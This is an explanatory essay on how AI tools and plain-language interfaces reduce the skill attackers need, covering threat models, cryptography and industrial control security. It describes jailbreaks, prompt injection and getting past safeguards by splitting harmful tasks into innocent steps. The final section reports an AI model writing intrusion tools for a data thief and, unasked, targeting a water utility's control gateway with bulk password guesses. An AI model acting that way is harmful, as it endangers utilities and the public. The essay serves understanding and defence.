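# Security when attackers need no skill: how threat models, disclosure and release decisions change

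## What attacker skill means in a threat model

Computer security is the practice of protecting computers, and whatever depends on them, from people who want to steal, spy, sabotage or cheat. Some of that protection comes from deliberate defenses, such as passwords, encryption and locked server rooms, and some comes from the fact that attacking a computer system has usually taken knowledge that few people have. This second kind of protection is weakening. Many products now take instructions in ordinary language, so anyone who can write a sentence can try to subvert them. Artificial intelligence (AI) programs can also do a growing share of the technical work of breaking into conventional systems for people who could not do it themselves. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) argues that "skill" and "ability" used to mean much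 the same thing and that, because of computers, they no longer do.

How much this matters for a given system depends on how heavily its defenders were leaning on scarce skill in the first place.

### Who might attack, and with what

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they can do, what they want, and what the defender is trying to protect. Schneier (2000), in *Secrets and Lies*, a book for general readers, starts from two questions that buyers should ask anyone selling a "secure" product: secure from whom, and against what? A telephone can be secure against a nosy neighbour but not against an intelligence agency. Nobody considers it a flaw that an operating system designed to keep out network intruders can't protect the processor from a hand grenade.

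A safe's rating includes a threat model. Schneier explained in his *Testimony before the Senate Subcommittee on Science, Technology, and Space* (2001) that a 60TRTL rating means a professional safecracker with tools and an oxyacetylene torch can open the safe in an hour. The owner therefore knows that the guards have an hour to arrive. The rating assumes a skilled attacker. If the manufacturer had tested the safe only against amateurs, the rating would become worthless once someone started selling a safecracking machine.

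A threat model also covers the attack surface, which is where an attacker can get at the system. NIST, the US standards institute, defines *attack surface* in its glossary as every point on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter the system, affect it or extract data from it. For a house, that means the doors, windows and letterbox. For an office network, it includes the login page and every employee's inbox. For software that acts on what it reads, it includes any place where a stranger's words can reach it, and there can be many.

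To use any of those openings, an attacker needs skill, access, time, money and a motive, in proportions that vary with the target. Skill here means the knowledge and practice the attacker must personally have. Somebody who rents a good break-in program has money and a tool, but may have no skill. Standards for industrial control systems grade attackers partly by skill. In *Click Here to Bring Down the Internet* (1998), Schneier compared online attackers with Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. McVeigh had to learn, practise on a private farm, rent a truck, drive it to the target and get away. Somebody attacking over the internet can stay far from the target, run little personal risk and use downloaded software.

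The need for skill may also have filtered attackers by motive. Any doctor knows how to poison people, but very few do it, and Schneier attributes this to their long training, which teaches professional ethics along with the knowledge. Readers commenting on his essay suggested instead that people who want to do harm seldom have the patience for a decade of study, and that teachers tend to fail students who frighten them. Neither explanation is backed by data, but if either is right, removing the need for skill changes what kind of person attacks as well as how many do.

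### Attempting, succeeding and profiting

The claim that "anyone can hack now" conflates attempting an attack, succeeding at it, and profiting from it. An attacker attempts an attack by launching it, succeeds if the target then does what the attacker wanted, and profits if the result is worth more than the attack cost. Making one of these easy does not necessarily make the next one easy.

Stolen bank passwords are a good example. In *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) studied thieves who targeted US consumers' accounts. Attempting the theft took little training or capital, and many attempts succeeded. One study they cite found 8,310 banking passwords in ten days on a single network of hijacked computers. Getting money out of the accounts was harder.

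The paper's argument rests on bank refunds. US regulations cap a consumer's liability for fraudulent electronic transfers at $50, and most banks refund everything. Suppose a password were enough to move money out of an account irreversibly and without a trace. Any dishonest customer could send her savings to a second account, report a theft and collect the refund, so banks could not keep offering refunds. Since they do offer them, banks must be able to either reverse a transfer that needs only a password or trace it to whoever received the money. The thefts from small businesses that the journalist Brian Krebs documented fit this inference. In the five cases the paper lists, banks blocked or recovered between about two thirds and all of the money.

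A thief with a stolen bank password recruits a "money mule", typically someone who has answered an advertisement for work at home. The thief sends $9,000 from the victim's account to the mule, who keeps $900 as commission and sends on $8,100 by an irreversible transfer. When the fraud is discovered, the bank refunds the victim and takes the $9,000 back from the mule, who has then lost the same $8,100 that the thief has gained. In effect, the thief has stolen from the mule and needed the password only to make the job look real.

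Mules are scarce. Florêncio and Herley quote an estimate from the network company Cisco that there may have been as many as 10,000 stolen credentials for each available mule. Skimming small sums doesn't solve the problem. If a thief takes $10,000 in a thousand transfers of $10, and each transfer has a probability *p* of being noticed, the chance that all of them go unnoticed is (1 − *p*)^1000. For that chance to reach one half, *p* has to be below 0.0007, which means fewer than one account holder in a thousand could be paying attention.

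If stealing passwords became ten times easier, unused passwords would pile up and their price would fall, but hardly any more money would leave the banks. Sellers were already asking only $500 for credentials with a face value of $10 million. The two researchers limit their claim to US consumer accounts, and cryptocurrency and instant payments have since given thieves other ways to cash out. Even so, stealing a password and cashing out are still separate hurdles.

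Most people take poor care of their security, yet most come to no harm in a given year. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) argues that this is because someone who attacks millions of people at once has to make a profit on average. Knowing the name of a customer's dog will occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million dogs costs far more than they are worth. *Security, Cybercrime and Scale* extends this reasoning and concludes that many technically possible attacks are economically infeasible.

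*Secrets and Lies* makes a contrasting argument. Schneier says a pickpocket whose trick worked once in a hundred thousand tries would starve, but a computer can keep trying and find a couple of dozen victims a day. The two positions are compatible because automation makes up for a low success rate when each further try takes almost no effort, but helps little when every victim requires some human work, such as researching a dog or talking a mule into the job. AI systems that can do research and hold conversations may reduce that work, so the old list of attacks not worth the effort needs checking again.

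### How skill gets packaged

Skill differs from the other things an attacker needs because one person can put it into a program and give it to everybody else. In *Class Breaks* (2017), Schneier compares mechanical locks with the electronic locks found in hotels. Picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time, and the attacker has to start again with the next one. With electronic locks, one person may discover a design flaw that allows a single card to open every door. If that person publishes the software, anyone can do the same.

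Schneier made the best-known version of this point in *Secrets and Lies*: "Only the first attacker has to be skilled; everyone else can use his software." He had made the argument earlier, in a July 1998 talk at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas, which Coffee (1998) reported in the *PC Week* column *Strong Cryptography Can't Protect a Weak System*. Schneier told his audience of security staff that defenders dismiss some attacks as too difficult for ordinary intruders, but an exotic attack is difficult only for the first person to use it. Similarly, a 15-year-old street criminal can fire a pistol without knowing any ballistics.

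"Script kiddies" were intruders who ran attack programs written by others. *Know Your Enemy* (2000), by the Honeynet Project, a group that studied intruders' methods, describes how they picked one known weakness, set a program to scan the internet for machines that had it, and came back days later to collect the results. Some were able programmers, but others, by the group's account, could do little more than type "go". They chose targets at random, so having nothing worth stealing was no protection. Some administrators found that strangers had scanned a new machine within two days of it going online.

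Ehud Tenenbaum, an Israeli who became famous in 1998 as "the Analyzer" for getting into Pentagon computers, was another attacker who needed little skill, if Schneier is right about him. He had downloaded an existing tool that exploited a flaw the Pentagon had not patched, although the patch was already years old.

*Tracking and Tracing Cyber-Attacks* (Lipson, 2002) graphs the pattern from 1980 to 2000, with attacks growing more sophisticated as the average intruder's knowledge declines. Howard Lipson worked at the CERT Coordination Center, which was set up in 1988 to coordinate responses to attacks on the internet. The graph's vertical axis runs from "low" to "high" without units, so it shows an experienced observer's judgement rather than a measurement. Lipson explains that experts build toolkits that a novice can operate with a mouse, and that many of these kits also cover the intruder's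 tracks. A second graph shows how incidents involving a single flaw rise and fall over time. An expert finds the flaw and breaks into a few systems. Crude tools appear, then automated ones, and incidents peak. Warnings and patches eventually bring the number down. On this account, most of the damage comes after the expert's work is over, from people who could never have found the flaw.

A ready-made tool doesn't guarantee an attacker much of a result. In February 2001 a young Dutchman, Jan de Wit, used a virus construction kit to make an email worm that posed as pictures of the tennis player Anna Kournikova. Cluley's *Memories of the Anna Kournikova worm* describes his programming knowledge as very limited. Antivirus companies spoke of millions of affected computers, but US investigators could list only 55 infections and $166,827 of damage for the court, perhaps because firms were embarrassed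 to come forward. Pinsent Masons' *Kournikova worm creator loses appeal* (2002) records that de Wit said he had acted without thinking, and that an appeals court upheld his sentence of 150 hours of community service. The kit got him past the first two hurdles, and the third, which holds back so many password thieves, hardly applied to him because he wasn't after money.

Some skill cannot be packaged in a tool at all. An article in the defence publication War on the Rocks describes operations that need a physical replica of the target for testing, probably including Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. Code tuned that finely to one target may be useless against any other. Even an ordinary script works for only one attack on one flaw, and its user is stuck if the machine has been patched. An anonymous commenter on Schneier's 2026 essay therefore argues that a defence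 that stops one script kiddie will stop any number of them, while a gap that lets one in can let in the rest. This holds only as long as they all run the same script. A tool that can read an error message and try something else might get past a defence that stopped the script.

### Models, agents and the attacks on them

A language model is a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what text comes next. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a language model behind a chat window. It has a natural-language interface, meaning that users give it instructions in ordinary language.

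Safeguards are measures the developer adds to prevent misuse of the model: training it to refuse certain requests, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring, and setting rules about who may hold an account. A jailbreak is input that gets the model to do what the safeguards are meant to prevent, and the attacker is the user who enters it.

An AI agent is a model that uses tools over many steps, for example to run code, browse the web or send email. Agents made a second kind of attack, prompt injection, serious. An attacker plants text in something the model will read, such as a web page or an incoming email, and the model follows it as if the user had written it. The user is usually the victim, and the attacker may never have touched the system. The attack works because a model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, with no firm barrier between them.

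### Two routes around skill

Attackers don't need technical skill when the target understands plain language. To try a jailbreak or a prompt injection, a person needs only to be able to write, and perhaps to be persuasive. Swindlers were using plain language to deceive people long before computers existed.

The other route leaves the target, such as a company's servers, unchanged and gives the attacker a tool that supplies the expertise. Script kiddies relied on fixed programs, whereas an AI agent can write a program, run it and revise it.

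*Script Kiddie Uplift* (Che, Poveda and colleagues), a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, measured a modest form of this second route. In the study, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight attack tasks, each a series of steps that experts had checked were feasible. Some participants had code written by AI models and others had only the internet. Those with the code got 0.88 of a step further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71) and completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. The weaker participants gained the most. When the researchers pooled the results task by task, those with the code were still ahead, but the difference was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with eight tasks. Getting a step further is also some way short of completing a break-in. The models dated from mid-2025, and participants used code that models had written, not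 agents working on their own. By July 2026 Schneier was describing models that could break into networks and steal data with little detailed direction, though they still did better when skilled people used them.

The route determines who can do something about the attack. When a chatbot is itself under attack, its maker can retrain it or limit what it can do. But a hospital has no control over the AI tool that a novice uses to probe its servers. It can only fix its own weaknesses and hope that the tool's developer has good safeguards. Schneier expects those safeguards to matter less as freely available models without them improve.

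Attacks on chatbots, and on agents that read untrusted text, use plain language, while novices who break into ordinary networks with an agent's help depend on the agent. Fraud can involve both methods, since the victim is a person and a model may write the message. Cryptographers are least affected by either, because they already assume a highly skilled opponent. A novice may also need both methods, first using plain language to get past a model's safeguards and then relying on the model to attack something else. Che and colleagues found that when they split a harmful task into innocent-looking steps, models rarely refused, even though the same models identified the danger when asked about it separately.

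## Cryptography, which assumes the most capable attacker

Cryptographers have assumed expert opponents for more than a century, and their modern definition of security leaves the attacker's skill out entirely. Encryption is therefore designed to stay safe even if expertise becomes widespread, contrary to the common belief that it is safe because hardly anyone understands the mathematics. Skill has still mattered a good deal in practice, mostly because people write faulty software and sometimes because somebody finds a faster way to do the mathematics.

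### The enemy knows the system

A cipher scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a short secret value, can unscramble it. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published *La cryptographie militaire*, which sets out six requirements for a cipher that an army could use by telegraph. One of them, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not depend on its design being secret, so that it stays secure even if the enemy obtains it. Many people handle an army's equipment, and the enemy will capture some of it. The army can then change its keys overnight, but replacing the whole system takes far longer.

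Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, followed the same rule in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) and assumed that the enemy knows the system. He also assumed that the enemy has unlimited time and staff, and proved that one cipher, the one-time pad, is secure even then. It uses a random key that is as long as the message and is never reused. An intercepted message fits every possible text of its length equally well, so skill does not help an attacker read it.

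Some manufacturers ignored Kerckhoffs and kept their ciphers secret. One was the maker of the Mifare Classic chip, which was used in London's travel cards and many others. By 2008 researchers had worked out the cipher's design, partly by photographing layers of the chip under a microscope, and found that it was weak. Free programs for copying the cards followed. Scarce expertise had protected the cards, but that protection ended once a few people had broken the cipher.

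### What counts as a break

One-time pads are too cumbersome for most purposes, so everyday ciphers use short keys. An attacker with unlimited time could try every key. Cryptographers therefore settle for computational security, which requires that every attacker with bounded computing time have only a negligible advantage. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali laid the foundations of this approach in the early 1980s.

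"Advantage" has an exact meaning, which comes from an imaginary game. The attacker writes two messages of equal length. The defender tosses a coin to choose one, encrypts it and hands over the result, and the attacker guesses which message it was. Blind guessing is right half the time, so

advantage = | Pr[correct guess] − 1/2 |

An attacker who is right three times in four has an advantage of 0.25. An advantage is "negligible" if, as the key length *n* grows, it eventually falls below 1/*n*, 1/*n*², 1/*n*¹⁰⁰ and every other inverse power of *n*. For a real product, cryptographers prefer to give actual numbers for *t* and a tiny ε such that no program running for *t* steps gets an advantage above ε.

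"Every attacker" here means every program that finishes within the time limit, including programs that nobody has thought of yet. An expert helps an attacker only by choosing a better program, and the definition already covers the best one.

The cost of trying every key is easy to work out. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Suppose an attacker has a billion machines and each tries a trillion keys a second. That makes 10^21 keys a second, roughly the rate at which the entire Bitcoin network was computing its own, different calculations in 2025. Then

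3.4 × 10^38 ÷ 10^21 = 3.4 × 10^17 seconds, or about 10.8 billion years.

On average, an attacker finds the right key halfway through the search, after 5.4 billion years. The chance of finding it within the first year is about 1 in 11 billion.

More attackers barely change this. With a million times as many machines, far more than exist, the full search would still take nearly 11,000 years. The defender could offset that increase by adding 20 bits to the key, since 2^20 is about a million. Moving from a 128-bit to a 256-bit key in AES, the standard modern cipher, multiplies the attacker's work by 2^128 and increases the defender's computation by about 40%.

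All of this assumes that no shortcut exists, which nobody has proved for the ciphers in everyday use. The evidence for it is that skilled people have looked for shortcuts for decades, published what they found and failed to break the main standards. Cryptography therefore relies on there being many experts who have tried hard to break it. One person or machine with a new idea could still be a serious problem, even though a million novices trying keys would not be.

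### Where expertise has mattered

In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher of Bell Labs found a way to attack SSL, the protocol that then protected online shopping, without breaking its mathematics. SSL used RSA, a cipher with a public key for encrypting and a private one for decrypting. Before encrypting a secret, the software added filler in a fixed format. Some servers gave a recognisable error when a decrypted message had the wrong format, so each reply leaked a little information. An attacker who had recorded a customer's session could send the server around a million altered messages and use its replies to work out the secret.

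Bleichenbacher's attack worked without breaking RSA, because the servers gave attackers a kind of help that the simple guessing game leaves out. Theorists had already defined stronger games, in which the attacker may have other messages decrypted, but many engineers had thought them excessive.

This attack took rare skill to discover but much less to repeat. Nineteen years later, Hanno Böck, Juraj Somorovsky and Craig Young found variants of the flaw at 27 of the 100 most visited web domains, and released a tool to test for it. In 2012 Nadia Heninger and colleagues recovered the private keys of about one in 200 of the encrypted web servers they scanned, because badly made devices had used poor random numbers and generated keys that shared a factor. Finding a common factor takes only school arithmetic. The scarcity of skilled attackers has protected cryptographic products with mistakes like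 these, and an AI agent that can read code or probe a server threatens that protection.

AI systems have also begun to do cryptanalysis, the search for mathematical weaknesses in ciphers. TweakTown's *Claude AI cracks post-quantum security test in under four hours* describes two results from Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. The model found a hidden symmetry in a weakened version of HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and used it to recover the whole key in 3 hours 42 minutes on a 96-core server. It also devised an attack on a version of AES-128 reduced from ten rounds to seven. This attack is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones but still theoretical. Neither result threatens a system in use.

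Results on 1,024-bit RSA keys, an old size that some equipment still uses, come closer to real systems. Schneier's post *New Attack Against RSA* describes researchers who forged signatures for such keys without factoring them, using 1,380 core-years of computing (a core-year is one processor core working for a year). The forgery works only on signatures without formatting or padding, and people don't generally use RSA that way. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, have since reduced the computing needed to forge signatures and to factor the keys. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. Anthropic and OpenAI have found other weaknesses and are withholding the details, but they say the US standards for quantum-resistant encryption are unaffected, according to CircleID's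 *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Cryptographic Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing*.

### The factoring records of September 2026

An RSA public key contains a large number *N* made by multiplying two secret prime numbers. Anyone who can factor *N* into those primes can work out the private key. In 1991 RSA Security published a list of such numbers as a challenge. The prizes lapsed long ago, but people still use the list to measure how large a key can be broken in public.

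The factoring record set in 2020 was RSA-250, which has 250 decimal digits, or 829 bits. Schneier on Security's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) put the work at about 2,700 core-years, done on tens of thousands of machines over a few months. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260, which has 862 bits. Sixteen days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896, which has 896 bits. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives both prime factors, so anyone can multiply them to check the result.

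Neither man needed a new algorithm. The best known method for numbers of this size, the number field sieve, looks for two squares that leave the same remainder when divided by *N*. With *N* = 91, for example, 10² = 100 and 3² = 9 both leave a remainder of 9. Their difference is therefore a multiple of 91, and it equals (10 − 3) × (10 + 3), which gives the factors 7 and 13. Nobody can find such squares directly for a 260-digit number, so the program collects billions of partial relations and then combines them by solving an enormous system of equations.

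*Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, by kjfriedo on the Czech site Root.cz, summarises Lu's technical account of factoring RSA-260. Lu collected 13.85 billion relations, 8.3 billion of them distinct, and reduced them to a matrix of about 656 million rows. Lu used an optimised version of the free program behind the 2020 record and moved the heavy parts to graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that AI companies buy in bulk. Devin, Cognition's AI coding agent, helped write and speed up the GPU code, tune the settings and organise the runs. The job took about two weeks and 4,900 GPU-days, worth roughly $414,000. Lu estimated that collecting the relations cost about a tenth of what it would have with the best previous public methods.

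*RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Weis used Claude and idle GPUs to factor RSA-896. Weis concluded that 1,024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with fleets of data-centre GPUs.

A rough calculation supports that. The sieve's running time grows approximately as

exp[1.92 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3)]

By this formula, RSA-260 should be 2.6 times as hard to break as RSA-250. Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the 2020 team, told Scientific American that he expected it to be roughly three times as hard (*Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*). The formula makes a 1,024-bit key nearly 80 times as hard as RSA-260. At Lu's efficiency, breaking one would cost about $32 million and take about five and a half weeks on 10,000 GPUs. This estimate could be well off, since the formula ignores memory, which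 becomes a bottleneck when the matrix gets very large.

Large companies and governments can afford that for a single valuable key, though most criminals would struggle to profit from it. Defenders have also had plenty of notice. NIST barred US federal agencies from creating signatures with 1,024-bit RSA keys after 2013.

In *New RSA number factored* (2026), the mathematician John D. Cook gives security levels of 74 bits for RSA-260 and 107 bits for the 2,048-bit keys now in common use. A security level is the length of an ordinary cipher key that would take as much work to find by trying every possible key, so the 2,048-bit keys are around ten billion times harder to break. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks factoring records, compares them with RSA-896 instead and gets about 35 billion. Both estimates assume that nobody finds a much better algorithm or builds a large enough quantum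 computer.

### What the records show about novices

Lu and Weis are both experienced. In 2019, Lu had already found a factor of a Mersenne number more than 25 million digits long, and Weis wrote a doctoral thesis on cryptography at MIT. Each knew which number to attack, which method to use and what a sensible intermediate result would look like. They also had access to hardware that few individuals could afford to rent.

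The records suggest that agents can take over much of the specialised programming. Their contribution is hard to measure, because Lu also changed the hardware and software when he brought in agents, and nobody has repeated the work without them. The gap of more than six years before Lu's record may be partly due to a lack of interest in a contest that no longer paid prizes.

Smaller keys are a better guide to what a novice might manage. *cuda-mpqs*, by Heinrichs and Januszewski, presents a free program that runs the whole factorization on GPUs. It factors a 100-digit number in under two minutes on a consumer graphics card. In July 2026 they used it to factor RSA-155, a 512-bit number, in about 700 GPU-hours. A team needed seven months to factor the same number in 1999. At the hourly price implied by Lu's figures, 700 GPU-hours cost about $2,500. The program already handles the mathematics,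 and a chatbot could probably guide a patient beginner through installing it.

A beginner with a few thousand dollars may be able to break a 512-bit key. She would run out of money trying to break a 1,024-bit key, and neither she nor an expert would be able to break a 2,048-bit key.

### Nothing comparable for language models

Language models have no equivalent of the 2,048-bit key. Nobody has identified a hard mathematical problem that a user would have to solve to get past a chatbot's safeguards. Defenders also have no setting like key length, which they could increase slightly to make an attack vastly harder.

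It is also unclear what would count as breaking a chatbot. Anyone with a computer can check Lu's factors by multiplying them, but whether a chatbot's answer is harmful depends on its content, what the reader already knew and the developer's rules, and reasonable people disagree about it. The same paragraph on toxic chemicals might be fine to give a safety officer but alarming to give someone else.

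Kumar, Agarwal, Srinivas and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, proposed a filter with a provable guarantee. The filter deletes pieces of a request and checks what remains. If it recognises a harmful request in its plain form, it will provably catch the same request after an attacker has added distracting text up to a set length. The guarantee assumes a limit only on how much text the attacker adds, and it does not cover someone who rewrites the request from scratch.

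Other results point to limits on what any defence can guarantee. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf and colleagues, 2023) uses a simplified mathematical model of a chatbot to prove that if training leaves any chance of an unwanted behaviour, some prompt can bring it out, and longer prompts can do so more reliably. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptographic assumptions to show that for some models no efficient filter can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The construction hides the harmful request in a puzzle that the model has enough computing time to solve but the filter doesn't, so the assumed hardness of the puzzle helps the attacker.

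These proofs establish that bad prompts exist, but not that an ordinary person will find one. Developers have to rely on trials with particular testers to learn whether one will. Even if a hundred testers fail, the next user may think of something they didn't, so the number and variety of people who try matter far more for a chatbot than for AES.

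## Industrial control systems, graded by the attacker's skill

Cryptographers plan for the best possible attacker, but engineers who protect waterworks, factories and power stations choose how skilled an attacker to plan for, using a scale in their field's main international standard. The lower half of that scale covers attackers with no specific knowledge of industrial equipment. A plant built to those levels depends on such knowledge staying scarce, and AI models can now supply much of it.

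### Pumps, controllers and obscurity

An industrial control system runs a physical process. In a waterworks, a sensor in a storage tank measures the water level and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small, rugged computer. The PLC repeatedly runs a short program that reads the sensors, applies the rules and sets the outputs. One rule might start a pump when the water falls below two metres and stop it at four, and another might sound an alarm at four and a half. Engineers often write these rules in ladder logic, a notation that looks like a wiring diagram. Operators watch and adjust the process on a screen called a human-machine interface. SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) software collects readings from many sites, so a few people in a control room can look after pumps across a county. The industry calls all of this operational technology, or OT,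 to distinguish it from the office network.

For decades most of this equipment had no connection to the outside world, so its designers saw little need for passwords. Many controllers carry out any correctly formed command without checking who sent it, which was reasonable when the sender had to be in the plant. The equipment was also hard to understand. A number stored in a controller might be a chlorine dose or the temperature of a bearing, and often only the plant's own drawings show which. *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the expertise and effort required often put hackers off.

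Control systems became less isolated because utilities wanted to check remote pumps without sending out a van, and suppliers wanted to do maintenance from their own offices. Search services now list devices that answer on the internet, so exposed controllers are easy to find. Markus Mueller of the security firm Nozomi Networks told Sabin (2026), in an interview for *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, that attackers might once have had to get hold of a device or pore over its manuals to understand how it worked.

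### Four levels of attacker

IEC 62443, a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems, defines security levels (SLs) by the attacker a system should withstand. PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)*, a short guide from a website about industrial system design, lists them as follows, along with an SL 0 for systems that need no protection.

| Level | Violation | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
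|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL 1 | Casual or coincidental | – | – | – | – |
| SL 2 | Intentional | Simple | Low | Generic | Low |
| SL 3 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to industrial control | Moderate |
| SL 4 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to industrial control | High |

SL 1 covers idle curiosity and accidents, such as a technician changing a setting on the wrong pump. An SL 2 attacker means harm but has only general computer skills and common tools, and will probably give up if the first few attempts fail. An SL 3 attacker can read ladder logic and knows, for example, what happens to a pipe when a valve closes too fast. An SL 4 attacker, such as a state's intelligence service, has the same kind of knowledge but far more money and patience.

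Owners divide a plant into zones, such as the office network, the control room and the emergency shutdown system, and set a target security level (SL) for each. An online guide titled *IEC 62443* puts most industrial zones at SL 2 and suggests that safety-critical ones may need SL 3.

Among the three levels that cover deliberate attacks, the attacker's skill changes only between SL 2 and SL 3, from generic skills to knowledge of industrial systems. An AI model that explains controllers to someone with generic skills weakens that distinction. Means, resources, skills and motivation also rise together on the scale, but a real attacker may have more of one and less of another.

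### Attacks that took special knowledge

Vitek Boden had worked for the contractor that installed radio-controlled sewage equipment for Maroochy Shire in Queensland, Australia. He left the firm, and the council turned him down for a job. Over about two months in early 2000, he drove around the district with a laptop and a two-way radio, sending commands to the pumping stations. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage ran into parks, waterways and the grounds of a hotel. Engineers at first suspected faulty equipment. A court sent him to prison for two years.

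Boden had the industrial skills of SL 3 and more than enough motivation, but fewer resources than that level assumes, since he was one man with a car. Few outsiders could have done what he did, because he knew this particular system and had the equipment to communicate with it.

Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and came to light in 2010, fits SL 4 much better. It could spread on USB sticks, so it could reach a plant with no internet connection. When it reached a Siemens controller, it checked for the arrangement of motor drives used at the enrichment plant and acted only if it found a match. It then changed the speed of the centrifuges from time to time while feeding the monitoring system normal readings recorded earlier. Its makers had to understand Windows, Siemens controllers and the mechanics of centrifuges.

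Such programs have remained rare. Waterfall Security Solutions' *2024 Cyber Attacks on OT Systems + Defensive Developments* (2025) counts ten families of malware able to affect industrial systems since 2010, three of them from 2024. It rates their sophistication as "nation-state grade", whoever wrote them. Waterfall sells protection against such attacks and so has a reason to overstate the threat, but ten families in fifteen years is a low count.

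### Attacks that took a password

According to MeriTalk, the Municipal Water Authority of Aliquippa, a small town in Pennsylvania, reported on 25 November 2023 that someone had broken into a controller that regulated water pressure at a booster station. The controller's screen displayed an anti-Israel message. Staff switched to manual operation, and the water stayed safe to drink.

The intruders, who called themselves CyberAv3ngers and worked for Iran's Revolutionary Guards, were looking for controllers made by the Israeli company Unitronics. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners investigated, and the updated version of CISA's *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* (2023) reports at least 75 compromised devices in the United States, 34 of them in water and wastewater systems. The controllers were reachable from the internet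 and had either the manufacturer's default password or none, so anyone with the manual could have got in.

The intruders' next steps took more knowledge. They replaced the control program with one that had no inputs or outputs, so the controller did nothing. They also changed names and settings to stop engineers from reconnecting remotely, and they prepared a separate program for each model. They had state backing and some industrial skill, but a beginner could have got in the same way. Unitronics closed that route within weeks with an update that makes users change the default password, released on 12 December 2023 according to an earlier version of CISA's advisory.

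Other attackers kept getting in by similar means. In September 2024, CISA published *Threat Actors Continue to Exploit OT/ICS through Unsophisticated Means*, an alert that mentions default passwords and repeated password guessing, including at water systems. In May 2025, CISA's *Unsophisticated Cyber Actor(s) Targeting Operational Technology* warned the oil and gas industry that basic techniques could cause defacement, disruption and, in severe cases, physical damage.

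CISA's *Pro-Russia Hacktivists Conduct Opportunistic Attacks Against US and Global Critical Infrastructure* (2025) is the best official description of low-skilled attackers. Hacktivists are people who break into computers for a political cause. The groups in this advisory search the internet for operator screens that accept remote connections, guess the password if there is one, and make whatever changes the screen allows while recording a video. They often misunderstand the process they are trying to disrupt and cannot predict what their changes will do. After breaking in, they look up which company the system belongs to, and frequently name the wrong one.

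These groups can disrupt plants they don't understand because they can use the operator's screen. Its designers labelled the pumps and valves so that staff could run the plant without reading ladder logic, and an intruder can use the same labels. Most often, operators have temporarily been unable to monitor the process and have had to run it by hand. In some cases the groups have caused physical damage, though by December 2025 they had not injured anyone.

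These groups also profit easily from an attack because they want attention. A video of somebody moving a slider at a dairy farm is enough, and they regularly exaggerate what they have achieved. Password thieves, by contrast, gain nothing until they find a way to move the money. A utility attacked by hacktivists loses working hours and may have to pay a programmer to restore the controller.

Disabling the safeguards on an industrial process still seems to take skill. CISA's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes attackers who again got in through exposed, badly configured controllers, then copied the control programs, altered them and put them back. At one site they left the ordinary functions running but overrode the instructions that kept the process within safe limits. Some of their changes disabled shutdown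 and alarm logic, so a system could become dangerous without anyone noticing.

Unlike moving sliders at random, that took preparation. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) summarises an investigation by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The group behind the Aliquippa break-in had spent 18 months assembling servers loaded with several manufacturers' engineering software. The controllers were reachable without an undiscovered flaw, so almost all the effort went into what to do once inside.

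### Monterrey

An intrusion in Mexico in January 2026, one of several that attackers have run largely through AI agents, gives some idea of how much of that industrial knowledge a model can supply. Someone broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey metropolitan area. The firm Gambit Security later recovered a large collection of the attacker's files and asked Dragos, an industrial security company, to help with the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 of these files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI.

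The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and to write and run the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to sort the stolen data and produce reports in Spanish. Claude's main program had 17,000 lines and 49 modules, all based on publicly known techniques. When something failed, Claude revised it and tried again. Dragos estimates that work that would once have taken days or weeks took hours.

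The attacker then told Claude to survey the office network. Claude found a server running a vNode gateway, software that passes data between a plant's equipment and its office computers. Although the attacker had not asked about industrial systems, Claude recognised the gateway as a possible route to the plant's controls and rated it a valuable target.

The gateway's login page required a single password. Claude read the manufacturer's documentation and drew up a list of default passwords and others based on the utility. It tried them in bulk, but none worked. Dragos found no sign that the attacker got into the control system afterwards.

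Claude therefore led a data thief to try to break into a water system. The attempt failed at a password, a barrier that was missing at Aliquippa, so it is unknown whether Claude could have helped the attacker do anything once inside.

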